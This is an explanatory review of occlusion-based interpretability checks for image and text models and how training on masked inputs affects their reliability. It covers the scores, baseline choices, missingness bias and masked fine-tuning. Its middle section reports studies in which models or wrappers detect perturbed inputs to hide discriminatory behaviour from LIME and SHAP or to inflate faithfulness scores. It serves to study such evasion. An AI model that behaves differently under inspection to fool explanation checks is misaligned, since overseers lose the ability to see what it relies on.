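# Training on Occlusion Signals and the Reliability of Occlusion-Based Interpretability Checks Afterward

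## How hiding parts of an input is used to test and to train models

Occlusion is a method for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model relied on. The tester hides one part, such as a patch of an image or a word in a sentence, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one. A large change suggests that the hidden part mattered. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on any system that takes an input and returns an output. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, also call it masking or ablation.

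Developers now use the same comparison to train models. Some train language models on text with words masked out. Others reward a model that reads both images and text when its answer depends on the image. This training changes how a model reacts to hidden parts, which is what an occlusion test measures. A test run afterward could therefore be more reliable, less reliable, or a reliable measure of something else, and researchers disagree about which.

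### What the tester hides, and what goes in its place

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used occlusion to test whether an image classifier, a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, was locating the object in the picture or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position.

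Even this simple procedure involves several decisions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that three choices specify each of 26 existing explanation methods: how the method removes parts of the input, which output it compares, and how it condenses the comparisons into a result for each part.

Removing part of an input is awkward because most models cannot accept a gap. The tester has to fill it with something, called the baseline. For images, the baseline may be black or grey pixels, a blur, or a patch that a separate generative model produces to fit the surroundings. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove tokens (words or fragments of words): deleting them, replacing them with a special mask token, setting their numerical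 representation to zero, averaging over possible substitutes, and switching off the model's attention to their positions.

These fillers have different effects. Blur removes fine detail but leaves large shapes, such as mountains, an example given by Covert and colleagues. A black square removes everything underneath but makes the picture unlike those in the training data, which researchers call out of distribution. If the model's confidence then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar picture, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

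Testers usually measure how hiding part of the input changes the probability that the model gives to its original answer. They can also measure the change in its error against the correct label. A misleading word can raise both the model's probability for a wrong answer and its error, so the word's effect looks positive on the first measure and negative on the second.

### The scores

An attribution is a score for each part of an input that states how much the part mattered to one output. The simplest comes straight from occlusion. Write f(x) for the model's confidence in its answer on the intact input x. Then:

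leave-one-out score of part i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Leave-one-out needs only d + 1 runs of the model for an input with d parts, but it measures each part's effect only when all the others are present. As Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) note in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, masking one token can make another more important, which leave-one-out does not account for. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a part's effect over combinations of the other parts. Computing it exactly requires evaluating 2^d combinations, which is over a million for twenty parts.

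Many attributions come from other sources, such as a model's gradients (how steeply the output changes as the input changes slightly) or its attention weights. Researchers use occlusion to test how faithful these attributions are, meaning how accurately they reflect what the model does to reach its output, as opposed to how convincing they look to a person. Occlusion is therefore used both to produce explanations and to judge them, so an attribution made by hiding parts may well do better in a test that also hides parts.

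For text, the standard grades come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have highlighted the supporting evidence. Here an explanation is a set r of highlighted tokens, and the tester runs the model once with r removed and once with nothing but r:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real evidence should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency should be low, because if the highlighted tokens are enough, keeping only them should lower it only slightly. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures, so sufficiency figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. When an attribution method gives graded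 scores instead of a fixed set of highlights, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens.

For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of scores that follow the whole ranking from most to least important part:

deletion score = area under the curve of f(x without the top k parts), as k runs from none to all

insertion score = area under the curve of f(the top k parts alone), as k runs from none to all

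With a good ranking, confidence falls early under deletion and rises early under insertion, so the deletion score should be low and the insertion score high. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different baseline for each. They started insertion from a heavily blurred image because an oval region revealed on a blank canvas could be mistaken for a balloon. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

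Later users have not given deletion and insertion equal weight. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its test images lie close to the original, whereas insertion starts far from it, at an arbitrary baseline (a black image in that work). This is a fair point about the early steps, but a deletion curve that runs to the end also finishes on a blank image.

### A worked example

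Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative, and one review has two sentences, A and B. The classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.9 given both sentences, 0.8 given A alone, 0.6 given B alone and 0.5 given neither.

Hiding A leaves B, so the leave-one-out score of A is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Hiding B leaves A, so the score of B is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. By this measure, A mattered three times as much as B.

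The explanation "A" means that the first sentence drove the answer. Removing A lowers confidence by 0.3, which is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and keeping only A lowers it by 0.1, which is its sufficiency. For deletion and insertion, the tester ranks A first and joins the three points of each curve with straight lines. The deletion curve passes through 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, so the area under it is 0.65. The insertion curve passes through 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.75.

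| Score | Explanation "A", or A ranked first | Explanation "B", or B ranked first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0.1 | higher |
| Sufficiency | 0.1 | 0.3 | lower |
| Deletion | 0.65 | 0.75 | lower |
| Insertion | 0.75 | 0.65 | higher |

A ranks above B on every score. The scores agree partly because A adds 0.3 whether or not B is present, B adds 0.1 whether or not A is present, and the two effects sum to the full gap of 0.4 between having both sentences and having neither. Effects in real inputs often don't add up this way. If each sentence alone were enough for a confidence of 0.9, both leave-one-out scores would be zero, although hiding both sentences would still lower confidence by 0.4.

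Only one of the four confidences, the 0.9, is for the review as written. The other three are for altered reviews, and every score in the table depends on them. Training can change those three without changing the 0.9.

### Three ways occlusion enters training

Ordinary training minimises a loss L(f(x), y), which penalises the model's output f(x) for differing from the correct label y. Let x′ be a copy of the input x with parts hidden, let D measure the difference between two outputs, and let γ and λ be positive weights set by the developer.

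**Masking augmentation** adds masked copies to the training data under their usual labels, so that masked inputs become familiar:

minimise L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y)

Hase and colleagues, for example, paired each training text with a copy that kept between 5 and 50 percent of its tokens. Madsen and colleagues use a version called masked fine-tuning, which draws the masking rate from the full range of 0 to 100 percent. This kind of training changes what the output on a masked input means. Covert and colleagues explain that a model trained on masked inputs with the standard cross-entropy loss approximates the probability of the label given only the visible parts. The 0.6 on sentence B would then estimate how often a review is positive when only B is visible. Without such training, the 0.6 may depend more on how the network happens to respond to blanks.

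**A sensitivity objective** rewards a large change in output when part of the input disappears:

minimise L(f(x), y) − γ · D(f(x), f(x′))

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a perception loss of this type for vision-language models. It rewards a model for giving its answer a different probability when a mask covers, say, 60 percent of the image. In the film-review example, a sensitivity objective that hides A would push the 0.9 and the 0.6 further apart.

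**An invariance objective** has the opposite sign, and x′ now hides only parts that somebody has judged irrelevant:

minimise L(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′))

A developer might hide the grass around a cow and penalise the classifier if its answer changes. In the film-review example, a developer who considered B irrelevant would train the model to bring the 0.9 and the 0.8 closer together. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a related method, in which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez penalised a model's gradients at input parts that annotators had marked as irrelevant. This penalises sensitivity to small changes in those parts rather than to their removal. Both methods depend on annotators correctly identifying the irrelevant parts.

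The last two objectives are nearly the same as the test scores, since maximising comprehensiveness is a sensitivity objective and driving sufficiency toward zero is an invariance objective. It is therefore important to know whether the developer trained on any test that is used later. We call a check "trained" if its method of hiding parts or its score was used in training, and "held-out" if neither was.

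### What "less trustworthy afterward" can mean

The complaint that a check has become less trustworthy covers three different failures.

An attribution method can fail on a single input by giving a high score to part B when the model relied on part A. Sarpong and Commey cite a case where this was done deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can make discriminatory decisions on real data while LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, return harmless-looking explanations. Both methods query the model on altered inputs, so a model that behaves differently on those inputs can hide what it does on real ones.

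Comprehensiveness can also rank attribution methods wrongly. A researcher who uses it to choose between methods needs the better method to score higher, whatever the absolute figures. Hsia and colleagues showed how this can fail by adding a wrapper to an ordinary classifier. When the wrapper detects that parts of an input have been removed, it returns whichever confidence improves the score. Otherwise, it passes the input to the original classifier. On a dataset of film reviews, comprehensiveness was originally 0.38 for LIME, 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for attention. With a wrapper fitted to each method, attention scored highest at 0.89, and the other two scored 0.82 and 0.83. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with a wrapper, well above any real method without one.

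The remaining failure is a misleading comparison between the model before and after training. The classifier gave essentially the same predictions and explanations on intact reviews, so attention's rise from 0.18 to 0.89 is not good evidence of a large improvement in faithfulness. Such comparisons can mislead even when nobody cheats, because the scores depend on the underlying model. For randomly ranked tokens, DeYoung and colleagues reported an average sufficiency of 0.005 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages) and 0.487 on e-SNLI (sentence pairs), where lower is supposed to be better. The random ranking probably scored so well on BoolQ because the classifier was poor and its confidence hardly depended on which words it received. The BoolQ classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.471, compared with 0.960 on e-SNLI.

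A check can fail in one of these ways and still be reliable in another. If training doubled every drop in confidence, the attribution methods would keep the same ranking, but comparing scores from before and after training would wrongly suggest that the explanations had changed.

### Three views of the problem

The most sceptical view is that occlusion checks were unsound even before anyone trained models on them, because masked inputs are far from a model's training data and its response to them is, as Sarpong and Commey put it, extrapolation. Hase and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues think that training the model on masked inputs solves this problem and makes the checks a valid measure of what it relies on. Hsia and colleagues instead cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. By that reasoning, a high score on a check the model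 was trained on may show only that the training raised the score.

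## The view that occlusion checks are unreliable on any model

If occlusion scores don't measure what ordinary models rely on, training on occlusion signals can do little to make the scores less reliable. The argument for this view begins with a problem that affects every masked run, whichever score the tester computes from it.

### Missing evidence and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier usually learns from intact pictures, so its training doesn't directly constrain its output for a picture with a black square in the middle. It still assigns a label to such a picture, sometimes with high confidence. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which a classifier of handwritten digits labeled an image of random noise as a digit with 91 percent confidence.

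To separate the effect of this unfamiliarity from that of the missing evidence, write g(x′) for the confidence that the classifier would have on the masked picture x′ if it could simply ignore the hidden area. Then:

f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − g(x′)] + [g(x′) − f(x′)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of the missing evidence, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of the filler. Many image classifiers cannot ignore an area, so nobody can measure g(x′) for them and subtract.

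The filler effect can go in either direction. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that tells black cats from white cats. Painting part of a black cat black doesn't remove the blackness and may add to it, so the classifier's confidence could rise as the tester hides the cat.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how large the filler effect can be. They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and compared two classifiers. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so they had to paint the removed patches black. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so they could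 drop the tokens for the removed patches without replacing them.

With half of each picture blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. With a quarter of the picture removed, most of its new predictions were unrelated to the original one. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost evidence. The vision transformer's original prediction lasted much longer, and when it did change, the new one tended to be related, in one case changing from flatworm to sea slug.

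Jain and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the black paint with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly identify many fully blurred pictures. Other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and InceptionV3, showed the same bias.

The bias also affected explanations. LIME scores patches by switching them on and off at random, and on a ResNet it needs a colour to fill the patches it switches off. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would.

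They then removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed, using four explanations for each classifier: its own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, all four changed the prediction at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the classifier's own explanation from a random one. On the vision transformer, its own explanation had the largest effect, followed by the copy's, while the ResNet's and the random one had little effect.

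This is strong evidence against testing convolutional networks with painted patches, but the vision transformer is a counterexample to the claim about "any model". Part of its advantage came from the architecture, since it did much better than the ResNet even when its patches were painted black. Dropping the tokens helped further. Training the ResNet on masked images also fixed the test for that model, and the opposing view starts from this result.

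More recent work has found the bias outside everyday photographs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studied medical scans, medical exam questions and tables of patient data. One vision transformer correctly found a brain tumour on an intact scan but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered other regions, although the tumour was still visible. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, has built-in support for missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two of the datasets.

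Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the model. They fitted one linear layer that adjusts the model's raw class scores on a masked input toward the model's answer on the intact input. The success of such a simple correction suggests that much of the bias consistently favours certain classes, which is less serious than the sceptical view implies. Their evidence that explanations also improved is weaker. They graded the explanations by sufficiency, but they had fitted the correction to preserve the original answer on masked inputs, so sufficiency would probably have improved for random explanations too.

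### Why rankings depend on the baseline

Besides unfamiliar inputs, another reason to distrust the scores is that they depend on the baseline, the shade painted over a pixel. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Pixel A has brightness 0.9 and weight 1, and pixel B has brightness 0.5 and weight 2. Painting each one black (brightness 0) lowers the output by 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so B looks more important. Painting each one dark grey (brightness 0.3) lowers the output by 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A looks more important. No input is unfamiliar to this model in any interesting sense, because it applies the same sum to all of them. The rankings differ because one baseline measures the effect of changing a pixel from its actual brightness to black, and the other measures the effect of changing it to dark grey.

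*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) computed deletion and insertion scores for 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 11 baselines, or ways of filling in the occluded pixels. Some baselines added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, some averaged or shuffled nearby pixels, and some kept only part of the image's frequency content. The deletion ranking of attribution methods changed markedly from one baseline to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a baseline that suits it.

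They also analysed linear models mathematically. When the filler is zero, hiding pixel i lowers the output by its weight times its brightness. Methods that rank pixels by this product therefore get the lowest deletion score. In a linear model, these include occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input). When the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is half the pixel's weight, whatever its brightness. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking pixels by weight alone is then optimal. Their proof seems to have a sign reversed, because positive noise raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so perturbing the pixels with the smallest weights first gives the lowest deletion score. Even with the sign corrected, the best order under noise depends only on the weights, while the best order under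 zeros also depends on brightness.

Insertion rankings were much more stable across baselines, but Picard and colleagues think this stability has a bad cause. They measured how unfamiliar each intermediate image was by its distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. On average, about 80 percent of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, so insertion favours whichever attribution method reaches familiar images fastest. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar, which supports the preference for deletion in *Making Sense of Dependence*, but deletion scores changed with the baseline.

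Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable measure, but Picard and colleagues found that this ranking also changed when they used a wider set of fillers. They attributed this to a trade-off in which fillers that removed more information also made the images less like the classifier's training data. The classifier often made confident predictions even on images consisting only of filler, so these fillers were not neutral.

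The paper proposes computing a separate filler for each model by searching for an image that produces zero activation just before the final layer. This gave a better trade-off than the standard fillers, but two models then get different fillers, which makes it awkward to compare a model before and after training.

### Filling the gap with a realistic image

One response is to fill the hidden area with something plausible. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, hide the top-ranked 10 to 50 percent of an image and use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to paint the classifier's second-choice class there. If the classifier then switches to that class, the hidden area probably mattered.

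In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, deletion, blur and average-colour fills often failed to separate real attribution methods from random ones. With those fills, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first on convolutional networks. With generated fills, Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad benefited from highlighting pixels scattered across the image, since painting over scattered pixels disturbs a classifier whether or not those pixels matter.

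They had to restrict their test to classes that Stable Diffusion can depict, and they stopped at 50 percent because beyond that the generator often just added a second object.

Zhu and colleagues use a diffusion model differently. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. Their method, called FUD after the title of the paper, keeps the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, replaces the rest with noise and lets the diffusion model fill them in. After every step it restores the kept pixels to their original values. Near the end, each step also follows a second instruction, which pushes the image away from the class y under test. Leaving out the random noise, the direction of a late step is:

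∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term moves the image toward what natural images look like. The second uses the tested classifier's gradient to stop the diffusion model from adding new evidence for y. It applies only in about the last 5 percent of steps, because the classifier's gradient is not very informative while the image is mostly noise. FUD then measures the classifier's confidence as more low-ranked pixels are replaced. A better attribution method should keep the confidence high for longer.

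The images were more familiar to the classifier, though not fully so. A detector of unfamiliar inputs separated ordinary insertion and deletion images from real ones with a score of 0.897 on a ResNet-50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For FUD images the score was 0.686. The rankings of the 11 attribution methods changed a good deal, as these four examples show:

| Attribution method | Insertion rank | Deletion rank | FUD rank |
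|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Local attribution | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Iterative search attribution | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Zhu and colleagues consider the new ranking more faithful because the images are more realistic and confidence falls more steadily as pixels are removed. Neither finding shows that the top-ranked method identified what the classifier used, and they had no independent way to check.

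Realistic fills can also undermine the test. When Zhu and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose half of the pixels to hide, the filled images scored 0.948 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical. The diffusion model had apparently reconstructed most of the hidden content from the surrounding pixels. If an attribution method leaves scattered pixels visible, the tested model's confidence may therefore stay high because the generator restored the hidden evidence.

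Picard and colleagues raise a related objection with a well-known example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good generator will paint snow back in if the tester hides the snow, and may paint more snow if the tester hides the dog. A realistic fill is therefore least informative about a classifier that relies on the background, and that reliance is the kind of fault testers want to find.

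FUD's second term should counteract this by pushing against the class under test. But people also follow a classifier's gradient to construct adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier without removing any visible evidence. Zhu and colleagues mention such effects as a reason not to score images that keep only the unimportant pixels. The test replaces the assumption that black pixels are neutral with the assumption that the generator and the gradient together remove the right evidence and nothing else, which may well be better but is harder to check.

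### Blank images and unreadable answers

Models that answer in words add another source of confusion, because a blank image can change the form of the answer. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models as drivers in simulated traffic in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*. A model received a picture of the road and chose an action, such as stop, slow down or steer left. They then replaced the picture with plain grey and measured whether the response depended on which picture the model had received. Their statistic, Cramér's V, runs from 0 for no dependence to 1 for complete dependence.

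One model had a V of 0.46 across all outputs but a V of 0 among responses that contained a readable action. The whole effect came from refusals and other unreadable answers, which made up 54 of 144 responses to blank images and 1 of 144 responses to real ones. The blank image changed whether the model gave a usable answer but had no detectable effect on which action it chose. The overall score could therefore be mistaken for solid evidence that the model used the camera to choose actions. Refusals are a likely source of such problems, since *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that adding a blank image to a text request changed how willing models were to refuse in 17 of 22 settings.

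Another model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, gave a readable action every time, but its test result was still misleading. It answered "stop" for all 144 blank images and "slow" for 142 of the 144 real ones, so its action changed every time a blank replaced the picture. But when de Curtò and colleagues swapped in a picture of a different traffic scene, it gave the same action 98.6 percent of the time. Its action depended on whether there was a road picture and apparently on little else. A third model, Kimi-K3, changed its answer on 77 percent of blank images, but it also changed its answer 79 percent of the time when shown the same real image again.

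All three errors are fairly easy to fix. The tester can score refusals separately from decisions, show the same image twice, and swap in other real images. With these controls, de Curtò and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the distance to the car ahead. It chose "stop" at a median distance of 5.0 metres and "slow" at 26.8 metres. The raw effect of blanking an image was a poor measure, but blanking was still useful as one test among several.

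### Whether comparisons survive

Even when the filler effect is large and the absolute scores mean little, a tester can still compare two explanations on the same model if the effect is about the same for both, because subtracting one score from the other cancels it.

The vision transformer in the experiment by Jain and colleagues is the best evidence that this can happen, because its own explanation did best, followed by the copy's, the ResNet's and the random one, as expected. Some newer tests use only comparisons. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), for example, counts how often changing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-ranked one.

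The case of SmoothGrad suggests that the filler effect does not cancel when the two explanations hide differently shaped areas. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise found that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the fall in confidence, and used random masks as a control. Such a control is most useful when the random mask matches the explanation in both size and scatter. Otherwise, a compact explanation may score worse than random dots only because the dots disturb the classifier more.

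Comparisons can also fail for reasons unrelated to the filler. Insertion and deletion scores may be nearly the same for very different highlights. In an example from *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), a tight highlight and one that covered far more than necessary had insertion scores of 0.981 and 0.986 and the same deletion score, 0.118.

Worse, a comparison can give the reverse of the correct result. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a measure that removes steps from a language model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Against human judgments of which reasoning was faithful, the measure scored 0.349, where guessing would score 0.5, so it tended to favor the unfaithful reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a model that actually solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing.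 *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models that answer from memory, since masking the relevant words may not change their answers. Replacing the removed text with more natural filler wouldn't fix either problem.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than "unreliable on any model". A single deletion score for a convolutional network with black patches is very weak evidence, and a ranking under one baseline is not much stronger. A difference between explanations is more trustworthy if it holds under several baselines and the better explanation clearly beats matched random masks. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat these scores as complementary evidence of what a model relies on, which seems about right.

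Comparing a model before and after occlusion training is harder than comparing two explanations of the same model. Training on masked inputs changes how the model reacts to filler, so the filler effect differs between the two versions even with identical masks, and subtracting the scores doesn't remove it. How much training can degrade the check also depends on how well the check worked beforehand. Real and random explanations already scored alike on the ResNet with black patches, so the check could hardly get worse there. The check did separate them on the vision transformer with dropped tokens, and training could eliminate that difference.

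## The view that training on masked inputs makes the checks valid

Supporters of masked training think that the problems with occlusion checks come from how developers train models, and that changing the training can fix them. They argue that a model trained on inputs with parts hidden learns what a missing part means, so a later fall in confidence when a part is hidden almost entirely reflects the missing evidence.

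The removal test failed on the ordinary ResNet but worked on the version that Jain and colleagues retrained on masked pictures, which is encouraging. The most detailed arguments for the view come from research on text.

### What people expect an explanation to mean

Hase and colleagues first argue that when a particular trained model's confidence falls under occlusion, the cause is clearly the tester's replacement of some words. They are questioning the standard complaint that occlusion confuses the effect of lost evidence with the effect of unfamiliar inputs. In their view, asking how the model would have answered if masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

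Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that a word was important expects to find out how the model has learned to use that word as evidence. That person doesn't expect the answer to depend on the network's random initial weights or on settings the developer chose before training. If it does, Hase and colleagues call the explanation "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

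They illustrate this with BERT, a widely used language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. The tester explains a prediction by replacing the word with the mask token, so the score is:

score of the word = f(word) − f(mask)

The mask token never appears in this training data, so f(mask) depends mostly on the initial weights and the settings. Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The word's occlusion score is 0.4 in the first run and zero in the second, although both models have learned the same thing about the word.

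This seems a better argument than the complaint it replaces, partly because it can be tested. If masked training works as intended, explanations should become more similar across models that differ only in their random seed. Hase and colleagues leave this test to future work and acknowledge they cannot guarantee that training removes the seed's influence.

### Counterfactual Training

Their remedy is masking augmentation, which they call Counterfactual Training. They hide words at random because computing a real explanation for every training text could take thousands of runs of the model. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact text fell by 0.7 points on average.

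To find out how familiar masked text was to a model, they removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens at random and measured its accuracy. They removed the same tokens with every filler, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the fillers. The differences were large on ordinary models. BERT's accuracy on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token. Averaging over plausible substitute words, the closest text equivalent of a realistic image fill, was often more than 10 points worse than the best filler.

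They then trained BERT on masked copies of SNLI, a dataset for classifying how two sentences are logically related. They used every filler except the substitute words, which would have required too much computation. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the fillers became nearly interchangeable. The only significant difference they report was 2.23 points, between zero vectors and switching off attention, with 80 percent of the tokens removed.

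This answers only part of the objection that occlusion results depend on the baseline, because Hase and colleagues graded explanations with a single filler, switching off attention. The ranking of attribution methods could still change with the filler, as Picard and colleagues found for images.

Explanation scores mostly got worse with Counterfactual Training. In the main results, which cover eight explanation methods on five datasets, comprehensiveness was lower than for an ordinary model in 39 of 40 comparisons. For random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the best, it fell from 55.78 to 31.62 on BoolQ. On SNLI, the sufficiency of random search rose from −1.54 to 15.38, where lower is better. Hase and colleagues think the ordinary model's scores were too favorable, because its confidence on strange fragments swings easily toward 0 or 1 and a search can find a fragment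 that scores well. They warn against preferring the ordinary model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain.

That reading is plausible, and it counts against a simple form of the worry about trained checks. The training rewarded correct labels on masked text rather than high explanation scores, and the scores did not rise. The ranking of the methods also changed in places, so the choice of model matters in practice. On SNLI, the Anchors method had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary model (11.93 against 20.00) but worse on the retrained one (30.96 against 27.08).

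But comprehensiveness may also have fallen because training on masked inputs taught the model to use more of the overlapping evidence in a text, so that losing any one part affects its prediction less. This change would lower comprehensiveness even if the filler effect had been small all along. Comparing the two models can't separate these causes.

The masking rates in training were also a poor match for one of the tests, comprehensiveness. The masked training copies kept at most half of their tokens, while the test inputs kept 50, 80, 90 or 95 percent. The 80, 90 and 95 percent levels fall between the masked copies and the intact texts.

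### Masked fine-tuning, step by step

Madsen and colleagues start from RoBERTa, a language model whose original training hid a small share of the tokens. Deletion tests hide up to 100 percent, though, and fine-tuning the model on intact text may undo what it learned about the mask token. They therefore train it on every masking rate.

Their method has three steps, starting with training. They leave half of the texts in each batch intact, which preserves ordinary performance. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate and hide each token with that probability. They choose the best checkpoint using a validation set that contains one intact and one randomly masked copy of each text.

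They trained RoBERTa in two sizes on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds each. On average, leaving out runs that failed to converge, masked fine-tuning did no worse on intact text than ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller model scored 94 percent on SST-2 and 99 percent on bAbI-2, a set of questions about artificial stories. Training on masked text alone was worse and often unstable. Masked fine-tuning also had failures, with up to three of the five runs failing to converge for the larger model on the bAbI tasks, and it needed roughly twice as many passes through the data as ordinary fine-tuning.

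A fully masked text is a simple test of whether a model has learned what a mask means. The only information left is the text's length, so a model that has learned this should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than that, while models fine-tuned on masked inputs matched it.

The middle step is a statistical test of whether partly masked texts are also in distribution for the model. It is needed because an explanation selects particular tokens, and texts masked this way might be out of distribution even if randomly masked texts are not. Madsen and colleagues use MaSF, a test that other researchers developed for image models. They run the model on randomly masked validation texts and record the distribution of each internal value. They then mask the test texts according to an explanation, calculate how unusual each internal value is, and combine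 the results into one p-value. If the p-value is below 5 percent, they treat the masked texts as out of distribution.

Unlike models with ordinary fine-tuning, models fine-tuned on masked inputs passed the test consistently, whichever attribution method chose the tokens to hide. They failed only on a few datasets, such as bAbI-2, when every token was hidden. The researchers attribute these failures to the test, because its validation data contains very few fully masked texts. A pass is fairly weak evidence because it means only that the test found no difference, which, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't prove that none exists.

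Finally, they measure faithfulness with an erasure curve. They mask the 10 percent of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest, compute the attribution again on the masked text, mask another 10 percent, and continue until nothing is left. They repeat the procedure with randomly chosen tokens. A faithful attribution should make performance fall faster than random masking does, and the score is:

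relative area = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) ÷ (area between the random curve and the fully masked performance)

Suppose accuracy under random masking is 0.9 with nothing hidden, 0.7 with half the tokens hidden and 0.5 with all of them hidden. If masking by an attribution's ranking lowers the middle value to 0.6, the area between the two accuracy curves is 0.05. The largest area possible without accuracy falling below the fully masked level is 0.2, so the relative area is 25 percent.

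A signed attribution can score above 100 percent because it separates tokens that support the answer from tokens that count against it, whereas an unsigned one records only the size of each effect. Hiding only the supporting tokens can push the model toward the opposite label, which makes its accuracy worse than if it had no information. If accuracy at the halfway point fell to 0.2, the relative area would be 125 percent.

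The smaller RoBERTa had these scores on the two datasets:

| Attribution method | SST2, relative area (%) | bAbI-2, relative area (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm (unsigned) | 40.4 | 96.3 |
| Gradient, L1 norm (unsigned) | 40.3 | 96.3 |
| Input times gradient (unsigned) | 23.5 | 92.0 |
| Integrated gradients (unsigned) | 45.3 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out (unsigned) | 54.9 | 96.3 |
| Input times gradient (signed) | −12.2 | 65.7 |
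| Integrated gradients (signed) | 105.6 | 136.3 |
| Leave-one-out (signed) | 171.3 | 136.0 |
| Beam search (signed) | 187.3 | 139.2 |

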